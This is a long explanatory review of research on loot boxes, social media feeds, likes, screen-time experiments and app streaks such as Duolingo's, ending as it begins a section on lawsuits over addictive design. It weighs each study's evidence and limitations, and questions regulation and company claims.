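In *The relationship between problematic gambling severity and engagement with gambling products*, Wardle and Tipping (2023) surveyed 2,080 young people in Britain twice, about a year apart. Buying loot boxes did not predict higher problem-gambling scores later. The estimate was an 8% increase, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 38% decrease to an 87% increase, so a substantial effect remains possible. The second survey also took place during the pandemic, after lockdowns had closed betting shops and cancelled sports events. Wardle and Tipping measured the severity of gambling problems, so their result doesn't contradict Brooks and Clark's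 finding about who takes up gambling.

Wardle and Tipping wonder whether skin betting, in which players stake decorative items from games, explains the link usually found between loot boxes and problem gambling. Among people who gambled in both years, skin betting had the strongest association with problem gambling of any activity. But in their fuller model, which included skin betting, loot boxes also had a significant association with problem gambling. That association stopped being significant only when they simplified the model.

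Eva Grosemans and colleagues surveyed more than 500 Belgian adolescents twice over a year. Those who had used gambling-like features in games were more likely to gamble with real money later, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Adolescents who play video games with loot boxes and other gambling-like elements* (2025). Belga News Agency's *Study suggests gambling in video games leads to increased gambling among teenagers* adds that the researchers found no evidence of the reverse. But the features included casino-style games and gambling videos, so the effect of loot boxes alone is unclear.

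Studies of adolescents have generally agreed with this one, while studies of adults are split. *Scrutinizing the Gateway Relationship Between Gaming and Gambling Disorder*, a research review, reports that involvement with such features, or with gambling advertisements, predicted later gambling problems in all five adolescent studies that followed people over time. Two of the four adult studies that tested for a path from gaming to gambling found one.

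When people buy loot boxes before they start gambling, the order is weaker evidence of causation than it looks, because children can buy loot boxes years before they can legally gamble. A teenager who likes games of chance would probably buy loot boxes first and gamble later, even if neither affected the other. Comparing loot boxes with direct purchases helps rule out a general tendency to spend as the explanation, but not a liking for chance.

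### Removing loot boxes from *Heroes of the Storm*

In March 2019, Blizzard stopped selling loot boxes in its free team game *Heroes of the Storm*. Players could still earn boxes by playing, and could still buy particular cosmetic items. Zendle surveyed players just before the change and again about two months later, and 112 people gave usable answers both times.

| Group | Players | Average monthly spending before | Average monthly spending after |
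|---|---|---|---|
| No gambling problems | 59 | $8.47 | $8.47 |
| Low risk | 29 | $11.37 | $6.58 |
| Moderate risk | 9 | $21.11 | $38.88 |
| Problem gamblers | 15 | $83.86 | $48.46 |

Problem gamblers' spending fell by 42%. They could have switched to buying cosmetic items directly, as people who overspend on everything might, but as a group they didn't fully do so. This fits the idea that random prizes attract problem gamblers in particular. The result is weak evidence on whether loot boxes cause gambling problems, because Zendle measured those problems only once.

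The result is based on 15 people. After correction for multiple comparisons, their drop in spending was significant in one type of analysis but not in another. The study had no comparison game that kept its loot boxes, so some of the drop might have happened anyway, for example if a few people had spent unusually large amounts in the month covered by the first survey. Players may also have spent their money on other games instead.

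The data were also messy. Zendle removed 91 people from the first survey because they claimed to have spent more in a single session than in the whole month. Fifty-eight of them had scored as problem gamblers, nearly four times the number of problem gamblers left in the final sample. When Zendle put such people back in, problem gamblers' spending still fell, but the low-risk group's spending fell too. A games company could test the effect far better by removing loot boxes for a random half of its players and checking the sales records.

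### What bans and disclosure rules achieved

In 2018, Belgium's gambling regulator ruled that all loot boxes sold for real money are gambling and ordered companies to remove them. The Dutch regulator objected only to boxes whose contents players could turn into money, and the French regulator decided that loot boxes were not gambling, according to Zendle and Cairns's first paper. In 2022, the highest Dutch administrative court overturned a penalty against the games company Electronic Arts.

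After Belgium banned loot boxes, Leon Xiao, who studies the regulation of games, found that most of the highest-grossing iPhone games there still sold random items. The ban therefore isn't a test of what would happen to gambling if loot boxes disappeared. Ordinary gambling is also illegal for minors in Belgium, but Belga reports that 60% of the young people in Grosemans's research had gambled in the past year, mostly in small ways such as betting with friends or buying scratch cards.

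Britain has relied on the industry to regulate itself. The government concluded in 2022 that loot boxes do not meet the legal definition of gambling, and the industry published its own guidance in July 2023. Xiao's team checked whether the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games followed it. The Royal Society (2025) reported that none asked for explicit parental consent before letting under-18s buy loot boxes. Only 23.5% disclosed loot boxes in their marketing, and 8.6% consistently gave the odds.

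Better compliance might not reduce spending by much. A player who learns that an item has a 1% drop rate may still assume that 100 boxes will be enough, though there is a 37% chance that none of them will contain it. A price such as "£200 on average, and one player in 20 pays about £600 or more" would be easier to understand.

On 4 December 2026, the British government published research it had commissioned on the guidance. In a survey of nearly 2,500 children, 45% had spent money on loot boxes, according to DCMS's *Government steps up industry pressure on loot box protections* (2026), a press release from the culture department. A third of parents lacked a basic understanding of what loot boxes are. Ukie, the industry's trade body, agreed to a four-point plan covering age checks, awareness of risks, clearer information, and monitoring. Tupikova (2026), in *UK Loot Box Plan*, reports that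 the plan is due in late January 2027 and that the government will consider legislation if progress is slow.

Other governments want to go further. The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act would stop games from selling loot boxes to under-18s, according to *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games* (Petrov, 2026). Fossum (2026), in *Kommentar*, dismisses the Norwegian government's own plans as unenforceable symbolic politics that might give parents a false sense of security. Belgium's experience supports the point about enforcement, although Apple and Google could enforce much of the law on phones by refusing to list games that break the rules.

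## Usage logs and field experiments on feeds and notifications

Scrolling through a social media feed is similar to playing a slot machine. In both, a person repeats an easy action every few seconds without knowing how rewarding the next post or spin will be. The comparison works less well for other parts of an app.

| | What the user does | What varies | Does acting more often bring more? |
|---|---|---|---|
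| Slot machine | Stakes money and presses a button | The payout | Yes, more payouts and more losses |
| Scrolling | Swipes | How good the next post is | Yes, until the good posts run out |
| Refreshing | Reloads the feed | Whether there is anything new | Hardly, if posts arrive in their own time |
| Likes | Publishes a post | How many likes come, and when | Posting more does, but checking more doesn't |
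| Notifications | Nothing | When an alert comes and what it is about | No |

Suppose a user's friends post at random times, once every 20 minutes on average. The chance of finding something new *t* minutes after the last check is 1 − e^(−*t*/20), which is 22% after five minutes and 95% after an hour. About three posts arrive an hour, no matter how often the user checks. This is close to a variable-interval schedule, on which Skinner's pigeons pecked steadily but usually more slowly than on a variable-ratio schedule. Checking again right away rarely turns up anything new, whereas a slot machine is just as likely to pay on the next press as on the last. But if the app shows different recommendations after every refresh, refreshing works more like scrolling, since each refresh brings new items.

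A swipe also costs no money. A dull post wastes a second or two, so a feed has no real equivalent of a loss disguised as a win, and nobody scrolls to win back what they lost on the last post. Users spend time instead, and may not notice how much until later.

The other big difference is that a slot machine's designer fixes the odds of every prize, while a feed is uneven mostly because people's posts are uneven. *The Engagement-Prolonging Designs Teens Encounter on Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) describes platforms as giving out rewards on "intermittent or obscured reinforcement schedules" that trigger dopamine and cravings. That description fits free items or tokens if the company hands them out by a hidden rule, but likes come from other people. Describing an interface also can't establish its effect on dopamine. Companies can still influence the variation in a feed. In *Attention is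 all they need* (2024), González de la Torre, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran point out that developers test two versions of a feature on large numbers of users and adjust the design to increase engagement.

### Likes and the timing of posts

Likes are convenient to study because platforms count them. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström, Bellander and colleagues, 2021) analysed 1,046,857 posts by 4,168 people. About half used Instagram, and the rest posted pictures on forums about men's fashion, women's fashion or gardening. The researchers wanted to know whether people post sooner when their posts have been earning more likes, just as a rat presses a lever faster when pressing has been earning more food.

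Their model balances two costs. Posting again quickly takes effort, because the user has to find and upload another picture. Waiting means missing the likes that another post would have brought. In a simple version, with a gap of τ days between posts:

Cost of the gap = *C*/τ + *R* × τ

*C* is how much effort bothers the user, and *R* is the average reward per day that the user has come to expect. The total cost is lowest when the gap between posts, τ, equals √(*C*/*R*). If *C* is 36, the best gap is six days when *R* is 1 and three days when *R* is 4. After each post, the model compares the likes received with a reference level based on these costs, and uses the difference to update both the expected reward and the gap before the next post.

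For about 70% of the Instagram users, this model fitted better than one in which each person had a stable average gap between posts that likes did not affect. Gaps were about 18%, or some eight hours, shorter when the model's estimate of the reward rate was high than when it was low. On the forums, they were 8% to 18% shorter. The simple version of the model implies that a 1% rise in expected reward shortens the gap by about 0.5%, and the measured figure for Instagram was 0.34%. Users also differed a lot, and when the researchers sorted them into four groups by their learning patterns, one group hardly responded to likes.

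Records like these can't fully separate the effect of likes from other reasons to post. Someone on holiday may take better pictures and post more of them, and would then appear to be responding to likes. So Lindström and colleagues had 176 people post memes on an imitation social media site for 25 minutes. Each post got between 0 and 9 likes in one half of the session and between 10 and 19 in the other, supposedly from other users. People waited 10.9% longer between posts when they got fewer likes.

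The experiment is decent evidence that likes affect how often people post, but it is no evidence of wanting without liking. Lindström and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people who got more likes were more satisfied with their posts and reported being happier, so users may post more because likes please them. Posting is also a small part of what most people do on these apps, and a model of posting doesn't explain why people spend an evening scrolling without posting.

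### Testing unpredictability on its own

In the model, posting depends on the average reward, and unpredictability has no separate effect. A user who got exactly ten likes every time should therefore post about as often as one whose likes varied around an average of ten. The experiment doesn't test this because it changed the average and kept the spread the same. Both ranges contained ten equally likely numbers, with a standard deviation of about 2.9.

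The missing experiment would keep the average number of likes the same and vary only their predictability. One group would get exactly ten likes on every post, and another would get anything from 0 to 20, averaging ten. As in the equivalent test for gamblers, the experimenters would measure behaviour, wanting and enjoyment separately. If unpredictability had half the effect that the change in average had, they would need about four times as many people, or some 700, to detect it equally clearly.

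Likes complicate a test of unpredictable rewards because they also carry information. A user whose jokes all get ten likes, good or bad, learns nothing about what other people find funny, and may lose interest for that reason. Notifications might make a cleaner test. An app could hold its alerts and deliver them in three batches a day, at fixed times for some users and at random times for others. Both groups would get the same alerts and the same number of interruptions, so only the predictability would differ.

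Shen and colleagues ran a similar experiment, comparing certain and uncertain points for running laps, but running laps is very different from using an app. It is unclear whether anyone had run the experiment on social media by 2026. A platform could have done so without publishing the result.

### Paying people to use their phones less

Experiments on overall use can measure how much of it people would rather avoid, even if they can't attribute that use to a particular feature. For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements and installed an app that recorded their screen time. They tracked use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, so their "social media" figures include some ordinary browsing.

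"Digital Addiction" defines addiction as a combination of habit formation, where using an app more today increases the demand for it tomorrow, and self-control problems, where people use it more than they would have chosen in advance. To measure habit formation, the experimenters paid a random group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. The group's daily use fell by 56 minutes, or 39%, relative to the control group. It was still 19 minutes lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that.

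The effect lasted, but it was fading. If it kept shrinking at the same rate, it would be down to about two minutes after another 12 weeks. Habit formation isn't necessarily bad, since people also come back to things because they have learned to get more out of them.

To measure self-control, the experimenters let another random group set daily time limits for each app. Changes took effect only the next day, and most participants could not immediately override a limit once they reached it. Using the limits was optional and unpaid, but 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them through the final weeks. The whole group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks, which is hard to explain if they were content with how much they used their phones.

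The widely quoted estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day, is more than twice the measured 22 minutes. The difference comes from an economic model in which habit amplifies overuse. If each extra minute in one period added half a minute in the next and a quarter of a minute in the one after, and so on, an initial excess of 22 minutes would grow to 44 in the long run. The principle is reasonable, but unlike the measured 22 minutes, the size of the estimate depends on assumptions about how quickly habits fade and how demand responds.

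Even the 22 minutes may be more than an ordinary phone setting would achieve, because the surveys guided people to choose limits that matched their own ideal. The experiment also took place early in the pandemic, when people used screens more than usual. But the modelled effect was larger when the researchers reweighted the sample to better match the US population.

Participants varied widely around the average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later policy brief, reports that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones.

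People can also overuse an app and still get a lot out of it. The brief puts the cost of self-control problems at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or $20.3 billion a year for all American users. It also cites estimates that a single platform can be worth $50 billion to over $300 billion a year to its users. Most participants felt that their phone made their life better, though 19% felt it made their life worse. For most people, then, the result looks more like having too much of something they value than returning to something they get nothing from.

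### Pauses, autoplay and alerts

Apps such as One Sec and ScreenZen insert a short pause before another app opens. Someone deciding whether to watch videos in two minutes may be less tempted than someone deciding whether to watch them now, so a short wait might help without locking anyone out. The pause might also interrupt a person who opened the app without thinking.

In their experiment, Allcott and colleagues varied how easily people in the limit group could extend a limit once they reached it. Some could extend it immediately, others had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and others could not extend it at all. In 2026, they were still analysing these differences with two other economists, and in their brief they describe the right amount of friction as an open question. The built-in tools on most phones let users override a limit immediately.

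Autoplay and endless scrolling differ from unpredictable rewards because they remove the point at which a person would have to decide to continue. A bill introduced in the US Senate in 2019 would have banned both and set a default limit of 30 minutes of social media a day. People might watch less after a company turns off autoplay because they have lost a convenience, so a fall in viewing would not show that autoplay had been harmful.

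The brief proposes a better test, which is whether users would choose in advance to go without the feature. An experimenter could randomly turn autoplay off for some people, measure their viewing and enjoyment, and then ask how much they would pay to keep it off or get it back. If they watched less without autoplay, it would be addictive in the brief's sense if they would pay to keep it off, but only engaging if they would pay to get it back.

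Switching off notifications reduces the prompts to open an app, but a user who worries about missing something might check it more often. An experimenter would therefore need to record total use, not just how often people responded to alerts.

### Quitting alone and quitting together

If people get little from an app, they should feel better, or at least no worse, without it. The largest test of this so far took place before the 2020 US presidential election. For *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered a random 27% of them $150 to deactivate their accounts for six weeks, and the others $25 to deactivate for one week.

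Those who left Facebook for longer scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The gain for Instagram was 0.041, which was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. For comparison, they cite an average gain of 0.27 from psychological interventions designed to improve how people feel.

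People who left Facebook spent most of the time they saved on other phone apps, and people who left Instagram spent all of it that way. The experiment therefore measured the effect of swapping one app for another more than the effect of using the phone less. It also included only people who would give up their account for $25 a week, and the most compulsive users may well have refused. CSMaP's *Deactivation Experiment* describes plans for a trial in many countries, after pilots with 894 people in three of them.

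Someone who quits alone also leaves friends behind on the platform. To separate this loss from the value of the app itself, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram (*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, 2023). The researchers told the students they would carry out a mass deactivation at a university if they could recruit two-thirds of its students, so the answers could have real consequences.

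| Average among users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment they required to quit alone | $59 | $47 |
| Payment they required to quit if the other participants were also quitting | $40 | $36 |
| Amount they would pay for all participants, themselves included, to quit | $28 | $10 |
| Share who would be better off without the platform | 64% | 48% |

These answers are consistent with each other. For a student who matches the TikTok averages, if a campus without TikTok is valued at zero, using TikTok along with everyone else is worth −$28. Being the only one who has quit is worth $59 less, or −$87. It therefore makes sense for the student to keep using the app, even though they would be glad to see it disappear. When the researchers asked users why they stayed, the most common reason was fear of missing out.

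When the researchers repeated the exercise with navigation apps, people wanted to keep them. This makes it less likely that the students were expressing a general dislike of technology companies or of other people staring at phones. The students thought there was about a 45% chance that the mass deactivation of Instagram would happen, so most of them probably took the question seriously. The version that Bursztyn and colleagues published in 2025 reaches the same conclusion for both platforms.

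This is the clearest evidence that many people keep using a product they would prefer not to exist, but it has little bearing on slot machines. Bursztyn and colleagues note that even people with perfect self-control can fall into such a trap. Many of Schüll's machine gamblers, by contrast, played to get away from other people, so quitting would not have lost them friends.

### Urges, enjoyment and habit

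The most direct evidence on wanting and liking among social media users comes from questionnaires. In *A reward and incentive-sensitization perspective on compulsive use of social networking sites*, Ihssen and Wadsley (2021) asked 240 young adults, mostly students at Durham University, about their urges to use social media and how much they enjoyed it. The table shows how their answers correlated with three self-reported measures of use.

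| | Urges | Enjoyment |
|---|---|---|
| Problematic use | 0.63 | −0.04 |
| Frequency of checking | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| Time spent | 0.35 | 0.14 |

People with strong urges to use social media checked it more and had more problems, but people who enjoyed it more did not. Urges and enjoyment were only weakly related (0.22). Incentive salience theory predicts this pattern. On average, problematic users enjoyed social media about as much as everyone else.

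The questions about problematic use followed the diagnostic criteria for substance addiction, which include craving. If the questionnaire asked about craving, the correlation of 0.63 partly reflects measuring urges twice. The result for checking doesn't have this weakness. Enjoyment may also have varied too little to predict much, because people who dislike social media tend not to use it. A single survey, like a single gambling session, can't show whether urges grew faster than enjoyment.

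A follow-up study, *The roles of implicit approach motivation and explicit reward* (Wadsley and Ihssen, 2022), gave the theory less support. It also measured people's automatic tendency to approach social media images. Most users showed this tendency, but it was no stronger in those with more problematic use. Only self-reported urges were related to problematic use. These results fit poorly with a theory in which "wanting" can be unconscious, because the measure that relied least on self-report did not distinguish problematic users from others.

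In a study by Anderson and Wood, 18% of 380 American Instagram users at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted, but only 2% had symptoms that suggested a risk of addiction, according to Nature Asia's press release *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025). That 2% is about eight people, so the true figure could easily be half or double. The participants' average age was 44, and the psychologist Natalia Martín-María told Science Media Centre Spain, in *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its "addictive" nature* (2025), that researchers should repeat the study with people aged 12 to 30.

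Anderson and Wood explored their suspicion about news coverage by counting American articles over three years. They found 4,383 that mentioned "social media addiction" and 50 that mentioned "social media habit". In another group of 824 users, they prompted some to think of their use as an addiction. Those users felt less in control of it and blamed both themselves and Instagram more. The label may therefore do some harm, though people who feel less in control for a few minutes have not necessarily lost control.

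The 2% is a share of people with symptoms, while Allcott and colleagues' 31% is a share of minutes, so the two aren't directly comparable. A person can spend 48 minutes a day more than intended on their phone without withdrawal symptoms or damage to their work. The researchers also define "habit" differently. Allcott and colleagues use it for any effect of past use on later demand, which could include a growing urge, while Anderson and Wood treat it as the main alternative to addiction.

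The psychologist Jacqueline Nesi takes a sensible middle position. She thinks "addiction" may be the right word for a small number of people who can't stop despite serious impairment, but not for the vast majority of users. *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), a Techdirt opinion piece against the recent court verdicts, quotes her.

The dispute over the remaining users should be easier to settle by experiment than by questionnaire. If someone keeps opening Instagram out of automatic habit, moving its icon to a different screen should make them open it much less for a while, because their thumb would land on something else. If they have an urge to see what is new, they will look for the icon.

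## Experiments and company tests on streaks and daily rewards

People also open apps to keep a streak of daily use from resetting to zero. Marketing researchers Jackie Silverman and Alixandra Barasch found streaks in 101 apps, including Snapchat, Candy Crush Saga and the language app Duolingo, according to Scientific American's *Why Keeping a Streak Boosts Your Motivation*.

Because a streak grows predictably, the experiments on intermittent and uncertain reward explain very little about its pull.

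### How a missed day becomes more expensive

Suppose a Spanish lesson always feels worth 5 units to a learner. On a tired evening it takes 8 units of effort, so without a streak the learner would skip it. Now suppose losing a streak feels 0.1 units worse for each day it has lasted.

| Days on the count | Value of tonight's lesson | Perceived loss from skipping it | Most effort the learner would make |
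|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 0.3 | 5.3 |
| 30 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| 300 | 5 | 30 | 35 |

The learner skips the lesson on day 3, has no preference on day 30 and does it on day 300, though the lesson is no better. The perceived loss may grow more slowly than in proportion to the streak's length. If it grew with the square root of the length, it would be 10 times as large on day 300 as on day 3, not 100 times.

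In a 2022 blog post, Duolingo described much the same change. Going from 2 days to 3 lengthens a streak by 50%, but going from 200 to 201 lengthens it by only 0.5%, so extending a streak becomes less satisfying. The company wrote that it then taps into "loss aversion", people's tendency to mind losing something more than they enjoy gaining it.

On Snapchat, a messaging app, two friends keep a "Snapstreak" going by each sending the other a photo or video within every 24 hours. If either friend forgets, both lose the streak, so it is harder to keep than a solo one. Someone who forgets on 1% of days has a 37% chance of keeping a solo streak for 100 days, while two friends who each forget that often have a 13% chance of keeping a shared streak that long.

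Many games give players a daily reward for logging in. A typical one might give 10 coins on the first day, 20 on the second and so on up to 70 on the seventh, for a total of 280. If a player misses the fourth day and the rewards restart at 10, the player gets only 120 coins that week. If the rewards continue from where they stopped, the player gets 210. The reset increases the player's loss from 70 coins to 160. An expiring bonus, such as 50 coins that vanish at midnight, also gives players a reason to log in that day, but the amount at stake doesn't grow from day to day.

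A "streak freeze" protects a Duolingo streak through a missed day. Learners can buy freezes with the app's virtual currency and hold two at a time. Someone who forgets on 2% of days, at random, has about a 0.2% chance of reaching a 300-day streak without freezes. If they start with two freezes and always replace used ones promptly, only three missed days in a row would end the streak, and the chance rises to about 99.8%. Illness and holidays make real absences cluster, so the true benefit is smaller.

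### Experiments on intact and broken streaks

People who break streaks may have lost interest, so comparing them with people who keep streaks going reveals little about how the streak count affects behavior. Silverman and Barasch (2022), in *On or Off Track*, avoided this problem by giving people the same history and changing how an app displayed it. They ran seven studies with more than 4,000 participants.

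Two researchers describe one of their studies in INSEAD Knowledge's *Consumer Streaks Are Motivating*. All participants did four strength exercises, but for some of them the app showed the fourth as not logged. Participants then chose between another strength exercise and a different type of exercise. Of those with an intact streak, 66.2% chose strength again, compared with 57.9% of those with a broken one. Because both options were exercise, the study doesn't show that a broken streak makes people stop exercising.

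Another study let people practise Portuguese or Hawaiian, with or without a display of their streak. Displaying an intact Portuguese streak made people more likely to continue with Portuguese, while displaying a broken one made them less likely to continue. Seeing a broken streak discouraged people more when they blamed themselves for the break and less when they could repair it. Almost half of participants were willing to do something unpleasant, such as watching an advertisement, to save or repair a streak.

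Silverman and Barasch conclude that keeping the streak becomes a goal in itself. That sounds like wanting without liking, but people with intact streaks also felt a greater sense of accomplishment, so displaying the streak may have increased both wanting and liking. The experiments were mostly short simulations with streaks of a few actions, so they can't show how someone feels about a streak that took a year to build.

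### Paying people for tasks in a row

*The Motivating Power of Streaks*, by Katie Mehr and colleagues, reports six studies in which 4,493 people repeatedly chose between a dull paid task and something more fun, such as a comedy clip. In one version, co-author Marissa Sharif told Knowledge at Wharton, some people earned a flat 3 cents per task. Others earned 1 cent for the first task, 2 for the next in a row and 3 for each one after that, but their pay dropped back if they chose the clip. People whose pay rose with a streak did more tasks, even though three in a row earned them 6 cents, compared with 9 at the flat rate.

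Mehr told the University of Alberta's *Hot streaks boost productivity, study shows* (2025) that this goes against standard economic theory. The conflict is smaller than it seems, because streak pay makes a break more expensive. Someone earning the top rate who watches one clip loses 3 cents immediately and another 3 cents over the next two tasks, compared with 3 cents in total under flat pay. Mehr also warned that streak pay would probably stop working if it paid much less than the flat rate.

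Earlier experiments help distinguish between the explanations. In *Paying Less to Do More*, Mehr, Silverman and colleagues (2019) had people choose ten times between a video and a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to check that a visitor is human. One scheme paid a flat 1 cent, and the others started at half a cent and rose to 1 cent.

| Payment scheme | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
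| Flat | 4.52 | 5.44 | 5.89 |
| Rises for tasks in a row, resets after a video | 5.25 | 6.71 | 7.03 |
| Rises whether or not the tasks are in a row | – | 6.01 | – |
| Rises for tasks in a row, without the reset | – | – | 6.88 |

*Average number of CAPTCHAs completed, out of ten.*

Rising pay alone did not work significantly better than flat pay, so requiring consecutive work seems to matter. But removing the reset made almost no difference, which is some evidence against the idea that people persist because they fear losing what they have built up. Mehr and her colleagues think streaks make people more committed to a goal, which could happen without any threat of loss. Still, losing a few cents in a short experiment is very different from losing a 300-day streak, and fear of loss may matter more as a streak grows.

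Syfrah (2025) describes a 30-day trial that should better isolate the effect of streak resets. Participants in a daily health course see either their number of consecutive days completed or their total. Both numbers rise with each lesson, but only the streak can fall to zero. The main outcome is the number of lessons completed, so the trial can test persistence but not whether the streak group enjoys the course less.

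### A trial with 60,000 pupils in Peru

The largest independent test was a field experiment reported in *Streaks to Success?* (Aulagnon, Cristia and colleagues, 2026). It involved families who had used a free maths app offering 30 exercises a week, which no school required. Over six weeks of the 2022 summer holidays, the researchers randomly assigned pupils to messages about their streak of completed weeks, personalized reminders with praise, generic reminders, or no messages.

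| Messages | Pupils who used the app at all | Share of weeks in which those pupils used it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 31.7% |
| Generic reminders | 6.7% | 34.2% |
| Personalized reminders | 9.1% | 38.6% |
| Streak messages | 8.1% | 41.1% |

Personalized reminders got more pupils to start, while streak messages seemed better at bringing back those who had started. The last column compares different sets of pupils, since the messages also affected who used the app. Overall use was about the same in both groups. Both got two messages a week, and the extra use came mostly on the days they were sent, so much of the benefit may have come from simply being prompted.

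Streak messages did not lead to longer absences than personalized reminders, so there was no sign that broken streaks discouraged pupils. Pupils who got streak messages scored 0.13 to 0.17 standard deviations higher in maths than those who got none. However, only about 1,500 pupils took the test, and scores did not differ significantly between the three kinds of message.

The pupils' streaks counted weeks, lasted at most six weeks and earned no rewards, so the trial is better evidence about gentle streaks than about Duolingo's. Aulagnon and colleagues note that Khan Academy, another education company, dropped its streaks because losing one for reasons beyond a pupil's control could be demotivating.

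### What Duolingo says about its own tests

Duolingo has published more about its tests than most companies, but it usually reports a result as a percentage, without the sample size, margin of error or length of the test. All the results in this table are the company's claims. The first two come from its blog post, and Aulagnon and colleagues cite the others.

| Change | Reported result |
|---|---|
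| New animation when a streak grows | New learners 1.7% more likely to be using the app a week later |
| Letting learners hold two freezes | 0.38% more daily users |
| Highlighting streaks | 1% more daily users, and 3% better retention after 14 days |
| Offering a "Streak Wager" after a lesson | 14% better retention after 7 days |

Most of these effects are small. Duolingo also says that learners who reach a seven-day streak are 3.6 times as likely to finish their course. But keen learners are more likely to do both, so the figure doesn't show how much of the difference the streak caused.

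Jackson Shuttleworth, who works on retention at Duolingo, said in a podcast quoted by Lenny Distilled that the company had run more than 600 experiments on streaks in four years. Even if none of those changes had any effect, about 15 would look like significant improvements by chance at the usual 5% threshold. A company with millions of users can set a stricter threshold, but outsiders can't tell whether Duolingo did. Some tests failed, including one change that, according to Shuttleworth, did not raise the number of daily users because it attracted only the least engaged people.

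Duolingo sends two streak reminders a day. Shuttleworth also said the company wants to give people flexibility when they start a streak, but less once the streak is long. This policy makes commercial sense if long streaks keep people coming back, and some learners may practise less when missing a day is easy. But people with long streaks have the most to lose when they fall ill.

PocketGamer.biz (2026) reports that more than 10 million Duolingo users had a 365-day streak by January 2026. That was about a fifth of the app's 50 million daily users. Subscription Insider (2026) reports that 84% of recently active daily users returned the next day in the second quarter of 2026, a record. If every user had the same 84% chance of returning each day, fewer than one in 1,000 would last 40 days in a row. A large group of users must therefore hardly ever miss a day, although freezes keep some streaks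 going when they do.

In June 2026, Duolingo let people restore their longest-ever streak by completing three lessons. Duolingo (2026) told shareholders that 15.4 million learners did so, nearly 8 million of whom had no active streak when the event began. People still wanted the restored number even though it no longer recorded an unbroken run of days. On its earnings call, the company said that these users were staying longer than people who return to the app typically do. That comparison is weak because anyone with an old streak worth restoring had probably been a keen learner before.

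Duolingo's daily users reached 64.9 million in the third quarter, up 29% from a year earlier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Duolingo Q3 2026* (2026). The restored streaks may have contributed, but Duolingo also changed its product and marketing during the year. Sriram reports that management expects lasting growth to come mainly from better retention and learning.

### Obligation and use without enjoyment

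The Charles Schwab podcast Choiceology interviewed Alison Nicholson, who began using Duolingo when she moved to Spain. She finished the whole Spanish course with a streak of well over 1,000 days, then continued with practice sessions, partly because she could not face losing the streak. Sometimes she noticed at a quarter to midnight that she had not done a lesson and rushed one. She said she was no longer learning anything new and would learn more by chatting to people in her village. She was thinking of stopping at 1,500 days.

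Her account comes close to describing use without enjoyment, but it isn't clearly compulsion, because she had not tried and failed to stop, and a rushed lesson takes a few minutes. The journalist Chloë Hamilton, who spoke to almost 50 people about their streaks, told the same podcast about a woman who drove a mile out of her village during a power cut to get a phone signal so she could play the word game Wordle. The woman loved the game, though she thought at the time that she was being a bit mad.

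A Snapstreak could put more pressure on teenagers, because a friend may take letting it lapse as a comment on the friendship. It also resembles the trap that kept students on TikTok. Someone who stops alone upsets a friend, but if both agree to stop, they lose only the streak count. If many pairs would be relieved to stop together, the streak is keeping up contact that neither friend wants. Photo counts can't show this, because friends who are tired of the exchange send as many photos as friends who enjoy it.

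### Telling help from compulsion

Many of the people Hamilton interviewed were happy with their streaks. One woman had written in her journal for 1,541 days and said it gave her a sense of purpose. Barasch told the University of Colorado (2023) that streaks are "a win-win", because people usually track things they are trying to accomplish, and the company earns money when they return. Allcott and colleagues found that people chose limits to help them use their phones less. A streak can similarly help someone who wants to study more but keeps putting it off.

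A streak could help the tired Spanish learner at first and later push too hard. Suppose a lesson is worth 10 units to the learner in the long run but feels worth only 5 tonight. On day 50, the streak adds the missing 5 units. On day 300, it adds 30, enough to get the learner out of bed with a fever to do a lesson that isn't worth getting up for. A company that only wanted to correct procrastination would therefore make long streaks easier to pause, which is the opposite of what Shuttleworth described.

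When Duolingo added a way to decline its streak goals, engagement rose, and Shuttleworth attributed the rise to users who actively chose a goal. Those users may have wanted help with studying, but their initial choice doesn't show that they still want the streak 1,000 days later.

A better test would hide the count from a random group of learners with long streaks for two months, while promising to preserve it. Researchers would compare their Spanish scores and enjoyment with those of learners who could still see their streaks, then offer to restore the count or remove it for good. A drop in the number of lessons would prove little by itself, since the missing lessons might be ones people rush through just before midnight to keep their streaks. Snapchat would need to assign whole groups of friends to the same condition, because a teenager who can't see the count would still hear about it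 from friends who can.

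## Company documents, trials and regulators' findings on addictive design

App companies publish few of their own tests, but lawsuits in the United States have made some of their internal documents public. Individuals, school districts and state governments accuse Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram), TikTok, Snap and Google's YouTube of designing products that addict young people. European regulators have provisionally reached similar conclusions about TikTok. These cases mostly depend on what a company knew and whether it acted responsibly, so a company can lose even if no one has measured how much a particular feature adds to compulsive use.

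### What company staff wrote

Many of the documents are exhibits to a brief that the plaintiffs filed in federal court in November 2025. *‘We’re basically pushers’* (Katzenberger, 2025) reports that the filing ran to 5,807 pages. The plaintiffs' lawyers chose the exhibits, and the docket of the Northern District of California describes many of them as "partially unsealed", so the public sees one side's selection with parts missing.

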